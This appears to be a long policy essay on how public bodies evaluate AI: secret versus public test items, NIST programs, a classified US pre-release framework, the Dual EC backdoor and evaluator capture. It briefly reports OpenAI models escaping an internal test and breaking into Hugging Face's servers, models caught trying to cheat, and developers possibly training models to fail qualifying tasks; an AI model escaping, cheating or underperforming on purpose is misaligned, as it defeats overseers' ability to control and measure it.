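If the 16 drug codes in the health records test had been secret, eClinicalWorks could not have typed them in beforehand, but nobody outside the program could have pointed out a wrong code. AI evaluators face the same tradeoff. Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train on it, but outsiders then can't check or improve the test and have to trust that it is good.

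### What each choice costs

The Ada program benefited from openness. Vendors had copies of its compiler tests and could dispute faulty ones, which the organisers then withdrew. After NIST stopped maintaining its SQL tests, an outsider could still publish a list of the faulty ones.

Mistakes can last much longer in a secret test than in a public one. Suppose 5% of the answers in a secret answer key are wrong. A model that got every question right would score 95%, and its developer could not tell whether the model or the key was wrong. The evaluator might not notice the mistakes either, until several strong models gave the same "wrong" answer.

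Public items have the opposite weakness, contamination. NIST's cryptographic server avoids it by generating new inputs, but evaluators can rarely do that for realistic hacking or biology tasks.

Evaluators also keep some test items secret because publishing them would be dangerous. Unlike the worry that models will train on the items, this reason still applies after the evaluator stops using them. An evaluator can publish a retired, ordinary programming task so that everyone can check it, but a question about making a toxic chemical, with the correct answer attached, is still dangerous.

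### A different answer for each part

A government can publish some parts of a test and keep others secret. The harness is the easiest part to publish, as AISI has done with Inspect. Outsiders can find bugs in it, and a developer learns little about the questions from seeing how the scorer compares two strings. But models may be trained on the harness's code and documentation, which could help them recognise a test from its default prompts. Evaluators can reword those prompts for a test and publish the new version afterwards.

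Test items usually need to stay secret while they are in use. An evaluator can still publish a few practice items in the same format, so that developers can fix technical problems before the official run. NIST offers cryptography companies a free demonstration server for the same purpose.

The method covers what the test is supposed to measure, how the evaluator chose the tasks, how many tasks there are, the token budget and the scoring rules. Publishing it gives developers almost nothing to memorise and lets outsiders object to a bad design without seeing the questions.

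Whether to publish the results is a separate decision. An evaluator can publish the score, the margin of error and the exact model version, but withhold transcripts that contain secret questions or a working attack.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched a program that combines secret items with a public method and public results. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on blind data, which the models' developers have not seen, in a sequestered environment that NIST provides. NIST (2026) says it wants to act as a neutral host and to use data that its owners would not release publicly.

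An organisation with suitable data can take part by contributing a dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data, but must accept a participation agreement and make the model work with NIST's API, the interface through which programs exchange data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified.

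In the first three tests, a model receives text and images and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists these tests' sizes and scoring methods.

| Field | What the model has to help with | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Reviewing variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
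| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The public safety score shows why a published method is useful even when the data are secret. A detection cost function combines two kinds of error, missed events and false alarms, and someone has to decide how much each one matters. In its standard form, the cost is

C = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share without one)

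Suppose 1% of images show an emergency. Model A misses 5% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 10% of ordinary images. Model B misses 10% but raises a false alarm on only 2%. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error per image is about 0.10 for A and 0.03 for B, so B is better. If a miss counts a thousand times as much, the figures are about 0.60 and 1.02, so A is better. A fire chief could argue about those weights without seeing any of the 3,000 images.

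NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. It also says it will post results for every system submitted, which would stop a company from testing many versions and revealing only the best.

The program has produced very little so far. It started with results from one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". The evaluation period began in August 2026, and NIST is accepting very few more models and tests in the first phase. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually, but warns that a model's score on the current tasks may not carry over to other tasks or data. None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability, so AITE would not replace CAISI's work even if it grew quickly.

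AITE may also have trouble attracting the most advanced models. Blind data stay secret if a developer gives NIST its model to run. But developers guard the weights of their best models closely, and may only agree to let NIST send questions to their own servers, which would give them a copy of every question. A contract can forbid a developer to keep or study the questions, but NIST would have to trust it to comply.

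### What NIST learned from testing face recognition

NIST has used secret data to test face recognition for about two decades. In its 2006 test, NIST supplied both the photographs and the computing environment. Companies now submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see. The tests are free and open to developers from any country, and companies do not have to reveal how their software works, according to *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026).

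Some of the tests are for algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Others are for algorithms that search a large collection of photographs for a match. By September 2022, Biometric Update counted 814 checking algorithms from 296 developers, submitted since 2017, and 369 search algorithms from 105 developers, submitted since 2018.

NIST says developers may submit to the main tests only once every four months. This limits how much they can learn about the secret data by trial and error, and how much luck can raise their best score. In the earlier example of 27 equally good AI models, the best score was about 10 points too high on average. With three attempts, a year's worth under NIST's rule, it would be only about 4 points too high.

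NIST keeps the photographs secret, so it can measure progress without worrying that developers have trained on them. It found that between 2014 and 2018, face recognition software became 20 times better at searching a database. The public rankings also give companies a reason to keep improving. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's algorithm rose from 289th to 178th place in one category in January 2026.

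Researchers, including a group at Georgetown University, had raised concerns that face recognition might be less accurate for some groups of people. In 2019 NIST published tests of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The most important finding, which was unwelcome to much of the industry, was that the accuracy of most of the algorithms varied from one demographic group to another.

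The two kinds of error have different causes. A false negative, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, often comes from a poor picture. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites bad lighting for dark or fair skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. A false positive, in which the software matches two different people, can happen even with excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a particular group.

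Grother shows how large the differences in false positives can be. He gives results on men aged 20 to 35 for one algorithm set to an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Ghana about once in 1,550, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600.

These differences grow when the software searches a collection. Suppose a man who is not in a database is compared with 1,000 men of his own age and birthplace. At the Polish rate, the chance of at least one false match is

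1 − (1 − 1/24,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

At the Ghanaian rate it is about 48%. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons, so they need their own tests.

Few outside researchers could have produced these results. To estimate a rate of 1 in 24,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 false matches, which takes 2.4 million comparisons. NIST measures the rate for 50 groups, covering five regions, five age bands and both sexes. It has access to immigration photographs that no government would put on the internet, so a public test was not a realistic alternative here.

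### Where the face tests fall short

One criticism is that the tests measure algorithms, not how police or border officers use them. Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable lighting, angles and sharpness. He also shows that very small, blurred pictures can make different people look alike to the software. A police force that searches with a poor still from a security camera may therefore get many more false matches than the leaderboard suggests. NIST says its tests are neither a certification nor a decision about what to buy, but vendors can still advertise a high ranking.

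Secret data can also contain errors that outsiders cannot find. In one collection of 12 million police photographs, some pairs labeled as different people received suspiciously high similarity scores. NIST found that some of these pairs were twins or siblings, but others were the same person filed under two identities, so the algorithm was right to match them. A developer whose score suffered from these labeling errors could not have proved it, because it never saw the photographs.

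People outside NIST can still check a good deal, because they know how NIST calculates each error rate, what score each algorithm earned and when its developer submitted it. Companies can compare NIST's figures with their own tests and complain if something looks wrong. As a result, a secret test has been useful in a public argument about bias.

### The US framework that nobody outside may read

The US government has taken secrecy much further in its framework for testing advanced AI models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up two separate things.

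The first is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not say that the framework is classified.

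On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not release it. It had not disclosed the testing metrics or a start date either (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that just because something was unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

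Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Later that month it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the legal authority for it.

The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that it had refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of what the government withheld, 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

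- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government was entitled to withhold them.

### Are the security reasons good enough?

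The case for a secret hacking benchmark is strong. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to avoid the extra review by training its model to fail the particular tasks that decide whether it is covered.

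There is a reasonable argument for hiding the names of the trusted partners too. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists. Thieves would also learn from a published list which organisations have a powerful model that nobody else can get.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify, at least in full. The government argues that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, and also cites the confidentiality of advice to the president and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. But the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The government also says it cannot separate out any part that would be safe to release, which is surprising for a document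 meant to explain a procedure to companies.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the procedure, the terms for taking part and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent organisations had published detailed analyses of what went wrong. The complaint argues that outside evaluators still cannot tell whether the government tests for this kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave gaps they assume it has covered.

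The secrecy also favours large companies. A letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has 28 signatories, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework, but warn that showing it only to the biggest AI companies could encourage regulatory capture and entrench those companies, since smaller developers cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

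Companies can't safely ignore the framework even though it is voluntary, which weakens the argument the government could make that nobody has to follow a secret rule. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

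Hickok also points out that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress, and that the administration had reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If the method and the results are both secret, outsiders could not detect that a benchmark was full of errors or that a favoured company had received an easier test. NIST's face recognition program keeps its photographs just as secret, but either problem would be much harder to hide there.

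### Can technology reduce the need for trust?

Evaluators could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every secret item before they test any model. They would add a long random string to each item before hashing it, so that nobody could identify a short question by hashing guesses. When they later retire an item, they would publish it with its random string, and anyone could recalculate the hash. A match proves that the evaluator did not change the item after the test.

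Retired items also give outsiders a sample to inspect. Suppose a test has 500 items, 25 of them faulty, and the evaluator retires 50 at random. There is about a 93% chance that at least one of the 50 is faulty. The selection has to be random, or the evaluator could release only its best questions. Releasing items would not work for those that stay dangerous after retirement.

A secure enclave addresses a different problem, which is that the developer does not want to hand over its model and the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to look inside. A test would go like this:

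1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test, and agree on what it may output.
2. The hardware loads the program and issues a signed statement containing its hash.
3. Each side checks the statement. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted model, and the evaluator releases the key to its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and outputs only what the two sides agreed, such as a score.

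The developer and the evaluator can then be confident that the agreed program produced the score. If they publish the program and the signed statement, the public can check this too. Everyone still has to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have broken into enclaves, sometimes through timing leaks like the one in the Minerva smart card.

Enclaves are also less suitable for testing AI agents than for tests that use simple questions. Evaluators need to read transcripts to find cheating, but a transcript may reveal the questions to the developer or the model's private reasoning to the evaluator. If only the score leaves the enclave, an AI monitor inside it would have to read the transcripts, and people could not check its judgement.

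CAISI is studying this general problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing on data held by other organisations. NIST announced the agreement in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026). The partners want to allow rigorous evaluation when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and they plan to use tools including OpenMined's PySyft. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. One application it mentions is measuring how much AI improves productivity, which may require companies' private records.

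With PySyft, a researcher can write an analysis using made-up data in the same format as the real data. The owner of the real data reads the code to see what it will do, runs it if it seems safe, and sends back the result. This protects the owner, but the researcher has to trust that the owner used the real data, unless the analysis runs in an enclave or someone else can check it.

| Method | What it can prove | To whom | What it cannot prove |
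|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | The evaluator did not change the items | Anyone, once the items are public | That the items still in use are sound |
| Secure enclave | The agreed program ran on the agreed model and items | Developer and evaluator, and the public if they publish the evidence | That customers get the same model, or that the test is a good one |
| PySyft without an enclave | The outsider's code does only what the data owner approved | The data owner | That the owner ran it on the real data |
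| Private inspection | An independent expert has examined the test | The inspector, and those who trust the inspector | Anything the inspector was not allowed to see |

The last method needs no new technology and may be the most practical for a classified benchmark. Experts with security clearances could examine the items, rerun a sample of the tests and publish a short opinion on whether the benchmark measures what the government says it does. Similarly, a judge in a Freedom of Information case can read a withheld document in private and decide whether the government has to release any of it. This could settle the dispute over the seven-page framework without first making it public.

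## Who can gain improper influence over a public evaluator?

Outside inspection is most useful when somebody stands to gain from a wrong result. A spy agency might want a flaw to survive testing so that it can exploit it. A president might want to suppress an embarrassing report, and a developer wants its model to pass. They would use different methods, so a safeguard against one may not stop the others.

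### Another agency: the generator with a possible back door

Cryptographic software needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. A computer gathers a little true randomness from its hardware, and an algorithm called a random number generator stretches it into a long stream. Some of the stream becomes secret keys, and some travels over the network in the open.

In June 2006 NIST standardised four of these generators, including Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC). The standard listed two NIST employees as its authors. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's *Dual EC* (2015) traces the generator to the NSA, partly through documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it had a reason to want a generator whose output it alone could predict.

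Dual EC works with points on a curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody has a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number, s, and outputs most of the digits of the result. It also multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a private number d and made P equal to d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

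d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

Multiplying an output by d gives the generator's next secret number, and so every later output. With ordinary numbers, if Q is 7 and d is 3, then P is 3 × 7, or 21. If the current secret number, s, is 5, the output is 5 × 7, or 35, and the next secret number is 5 × 21, or 105, which is also 3 × 35. Anyone can find this d by dividing 21 by 7, but on the curve only the person who chose the points would know it.

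The real generator omits the first few digits of each result, so an attacker has to try every possibility for the missing digits, which a computer can do quickly. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that an attacker needs only 32 bytes of output.

### The warnings before and after 2006

John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, asked in October 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who was working on a parallel industry standard, replied that it was essentially the public half of a random key. Someone might therefore have kept the private half. Johnson added that Q could have come from an open method that anyone could repeat, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and barred him from discussing it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not seen why this mattered.

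In one draft, Kelsey marked his own passage on Dual EC's security with the note "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. An earlier note in the same draft suggested "one of the NSA guys".

In spring 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands raised a different objection in papers showing that Dual EC's output was not random enough. NIST still standardised it, although it was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

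In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced at a large cryptography conference that Dual EC might have a back door, and explained how it would work. NIST told one critic that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept the generator in the standard. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could easily have kept the algorithm and removed the suspicion by recommending a new Q generated by an open method.

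At the time, most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Dozens of commercial products also turned out to include the generator, and it was the default in a library sold by RSA Security. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default.

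The evidence for a deliberate back door in Dual EC is strong but circumstantial. The website Project Bullrun analyses how attackers could exploit Dual EC, but does not try to settle whether the algorithm's designers built in a back door.

### How the tests certified a weak design

According to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), NIST issued 73 validation certificates for Dual EC products between July 2008 and March 2014, all after the Microsoft researchers' warning. The tests worked as intended. They checked whether a product gave the outputs that the standard required, so a product that correctly implemented the weak design passed.

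The testing program also steered vendors away from a safer version. The standard allowed vendors to generate their own points, but when OpenSSL's developers asked their accredited laboratory whether they had a choice, it told them that a validated module had to use the suspicious points.

The tests also missed an ordinary programming mistake. OpenSSL's version of Dual EC failed whenever anyone tried to use it normally, but it worked in the special mode the tests required, and it passed several hundred times. Two researchers at Johns Hopkins University found the fault. Fortunately, it meant that nobody could have been relying on OpenSSL's copy.

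### What the 2014 review changed

After the disclosures, NIST's director asked an outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to review how the agency wrote its cryptographic standards. The committee convened a panel of experts. According to Kelsey (2015), the experts reported individually in June 2014, and the committee agreed on its recommendations the next month. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes the individual reports along with the committee's recommendations.

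The experts concluded that NIST had ignored the concerns in 2006 because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers and open up its procedures. NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, but it had to be able to judge and reject it. NIST (2014) listed its responses, which included removing Dual EC from the draft standard, reviewing its other cryptographic guidance and joining an outside research forum.

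These reforms addressed the right weakness, since Kelsey's notes show that a capable author relied on the NSA to tell him whether its own design was safe. It is hard to know whether the reforms would stop a better-hidden attempt, because the public learned about this one largely from a leak.

The NSA now has a large role in testing AI. Under the June 2026 executive order, it shares the classified hacking benchmark with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Republican senator Budd (2026) notes that the NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CISA might have limited the NSA's influence, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

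There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted an AI test. But the agency has a similar conflict of interest, because it may want to use a model's hacking skills before others learn how good those skills are. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem in Dual EC because NIST had published the algorithm, whereas nobody outside government can examine a classified benchmark this way.

### The government of the day: the halt to CAISI's reports

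A government can influence its evaluator much more simply, by giving it an order. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results inside government.

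The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials disagreed with the plan and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Budd accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

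Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack or a list of unfixed flaws, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall score, which developers often publish themselves. The halt also continued after the publication of any new explanation. In November, the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

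The halt was not complete, however. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI has continued to issue draft guidance. Publishing selectively can be worse than publishing nothing, because a government that releases its evaluator's reports on foreign models but not on domestic ones can mislead the public even if every figure is accurate.

The administration has also controlled who runs the centre. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

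In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited two White House officials, including Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

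Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, since more influence would also give people more reason to try to control the centre. It has had little influence until now. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to withdraw them in June, but its results had little effect on the decision.

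### What law protects CAISI and AISI?

No statute protected CAISI from any of these orders. The Commerce Secretary re-established it in 2025 by his own decision, and no law sets out its duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House science committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026, would write the centre into law. It would authorise $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he then withdrew.

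The bill has moved slowly since. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Three more ambitious proposals, none of which is law, would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

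AISI has more money and better connections in government than CAISI, but not much more legal protection. British ministers set it up inside a government department without an act of Parliament. When they renamed it in February 2025, they also announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That was a legitimate, public political choice, but it shows that ministers can decide what AISI studies, and they could probably tell it to stop publishing too.

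### The tested industry: access, credits and staff

A developer cannot give a public evaluator orders, but it may control something the evaluator needs. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a framework for finding this kind of dependence. It has four parts:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, funding and models that the test relies on.
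- **Access:** the terms on which the evaluator gets these resources, such as how long it may use them and whether it may publish.
- **Adequacy:** whether the resources are good enough for a rigorous test that fits the place where people will use the model.
- **Independence:** whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. The table shows six of the African cases.

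| Project | Who designed the evaluation | What it ran on | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's part in a joint test of ten languages | Mainly Singapore | Singapore's platform | None |
| Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Partly Kenya | Systems run by the lead institutes | Minimal |
| Uhura, a language benchmark | African researchers | Commercial models, with free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
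| InkubaLM, a language model and its tests | African researchers | Free credits from Microsoft | Partial |
| Sunbird's speech recognition tests | African researchers | Computing paid for by a foundation | High |
| SAfriSenti, tests of sentiment analysis | African researchers | University hardware and rented computing | High |

No project gained more than partial independence just by designing the test. The two that reached a high level of independence also controlled their resources, one of them with volunteers and a small budget. Free credits from a company are less secure because they expire and the company can decline to renew them. An evaluator that needs more credits next year may hesitate to publish a harsh finding, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

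Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so independence is linked to control over resources partly by definition. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result, and none of the cases documents a company punishing an evaluator for a finding.

Rich governments can buy their own computers, but they still depend on developers for access to models. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a resource only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will. By that standard, neither AISI nor CAISI controls its access to unreleased models. A developer that disliked a report could give the evaluator its next model a few days before launch instead of a few weeks, or withhold the model's written reasoning, and call either one a practical necessity.

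AISI's record suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. It has published the rates at which named models tried to cheat. In the documents they release with new models, both OpenAI and Anthropic list flaws that AISI found. But outsiders cannot see whether AISI has softened or dropped other findings to protect its access.

Hiring creates a similar dilemma. The people who best understand advanced models have often worked at the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. They may have friends, shares or future job prospects at a company they test, so a public evaluator should make them disclose financial interests and keep them from testing a recent employer's models. Refusing to hire them would be worse, because the evaluator might then have to ask the companies what its own results mean, much as NIST asked the NSA about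 Dual EC.

### Who writes the questions?

Companies can also influence a test by supplying it. Scale AI, which wrote the DualChem chemistry benchmark with the US centre, builds testing systems for private companies, according to FedScoop. In 2025 Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale.

A supplier that also works for AI developers could share secret questions with a client, or favour subjects in which the client's models do well. Either could also happen by accident if the same chemists write training data for a developer and test questions for the government. There is no evidence that Scale has done any of this, and it has a commercial reason to protect its reputation. But owning the harness gives a government little protection if such a supplier writes and holds the questions.

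The government could check by writing a second set of questions on the same subject. Suppose a client's model scores 67% on the supplier's questions and 55% on the government's, while models from other companies drop by only 4 points on average. Slightly harder questions might explain the 4-point drop, but not the client's extra 8 points. With 600 questions in each set, the margin of error on one model's drop is about 6 points, so the government should look for the same pattern in several of the client's models before accusing anyone.

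Vendors that choose and pay the laboratory that tests them have more direct influence over it, a problem the cryptographic program also has.

### Does public ownership reduce capture or concentrate it?

Whittlestone and Clark expected public ownership to stop companies from evaluating their own products, and the older programs give some support for this. NIST published unwelcome findings about demographic differences in face recognition. The big database companies themselves argued that customers would not trust an SQL test owned by vendors.

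Dual EC supports the opposite argument, that a public body gives anyone seeking influence a single place to apply it. Because companies and other standards bodies trusted NIST, one bad decision there spread into dozens of products. Similarly, the June order alone stopped most of what the public could learn from CAISI. If a single private benchmark had gone wrong, people could have turned to its competitors.

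The state can also influence private bodies. The NSA reportedly influenced RSA, a private company, with a contract. As a public agency, NIST had to release records that helped outsiders reconstruct what had happened, whereas a company could have kept its emails private.

Public ownership therefore mainly changes who can improperly influence a test. It reduces developers' control over the questions and scoring, but not over access to their models, and it makes political interference easier. A public evaluator is probably worth having if its results can be compared with those of other evaluators. It is much riskier if the law recognises only its results, or if private evaluators lose access to models once a public one exists.

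### Which checks would work?

Open code makes tampering easier to find but does not force anyone to act. The Dual EC algorithm was public, and researchers explained the danger in 2007, yet NIST kept certifying products that used it for more than six years. A public evaluator should have to answer serious technical objections in writing by a deadline.

It should also have to explain choices that look arbitrary. Nobody could tell from the published value of Q how the NSA had chosen it. An official could likewise choose the token budget in an AI test for an undisclosed reason. Models often score much lower with a small budget, so an official who wanted a model to look safe could set a low one, and the code would still run exactly as published.

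Outside reviewers can examine such choices if they see the internal discussion as well as the final test. The 2014 review of NIST was useful, but it came seven years after the public warning, and only because the director asked for it. Regular reviews would not depend on a scandal or on the goodwill of the person in charge. Publishing each reviewer's opinion, as VCAT did, makes it harder to hide disagreement behind a cautious joint statement.

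When several countries run the same tests, this protects against an order from one government. When CAISI's reports stopped in June, AISI could still publish its own. But an international process can also spread one country's mistake. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries at the international standards body ISO supported a draft standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, and ISO adopted it in 2005.

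The joint AI tests have a milder version of this weakness. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools, and there is no record of two members, Kenya and Canada, running a model in any of the three tests. In the test of agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring tools.

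If three institutes check a faulty scorer independently and each has an 80% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If two of them accept the third's result instead, the chance is 20%. Countries can share a harness such as Inspect to save money, but at least some of them should write their own test items and check the scoring themselves.

Statutory independence would help protect a public evaluator from political orders, depending on what the statute contains. NIST's firm basis in law did not prevent it from standardising Dual EC, nor did it prevent a September 2026 executive order from making NIST replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to close, but it could still receive orders about what to publish. Stronger protection would include a fixed term for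 the director, several years of funding and a ban on political changes to technical findings. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far Congress can shield such an official from the president.

A duty to publish is more modest and might be easier to enforce. The law could require a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of the model's release, with the score, the margin of error and the main settings. If officials withheld any of it for security reasons, they would have to say so, name the person who decided and give the full report to a committee of legislators. Officials could still have kept dangerous details secret under the June order, but they would have had to justify each omission.

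Developers might respond by sharing less, since CAISI's access depends on voluntary agreements that promise confidentiality. Publishing only after a model's release would address some of their concerns, and a legal duty to provide access would remove the threat of their withholding it. The publication rule would also have to treat domestic and foreign models alike, or a government could comply by publishing only the results it wanted people to see.

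## Can accredited private laboratories do the work instead?

Governments could accredit private laboratories to test AI instead of running the tests themselves. Laboratories can pay engineers more than the civil service does, and a president who can silence one government office would find it harder to silence several companies. The US already tests cryptographic products this way. Whether it would work for AI depends on what accreditors check, and on who chooses and pays the laboratory.

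### How NIST accredits a laboratory

NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration, and adds requirements for particular fields. It can create a program for a new field when a law requires one, or when a company or agency requests one and can show a need. NVLAP could therefore start accrediting AI evaluators without an act of Congress.

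A NIST handbook (2020) describes how the agency's accreditation program, NVLAP, assesses a laboratory. The laboratory applies, pays a fee and sends in its procedures. NVLAP picks an assessor who knows the relevant tests, and the laboratory can object if the assessor has a conflict of interest. The assessor's visit usually takes one to five days. The assessor works through a standard checklist, interviews staff, examines equipment and may watch demonstrations of the tests. The laboratory then has 30 days to explain the cause of each fault and either show that the fault is fixed or submit a plan to fix it.

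NVLAP also requires proficiency tests in most fields. A laboratory might measure an object whose properties NVLAP knows, or test the same material as other laboratories so that NVLAP can compare their results. If a laboratory fails or skips a test and does not resolve the problem, NVLAP denies or suspends its accreditation.

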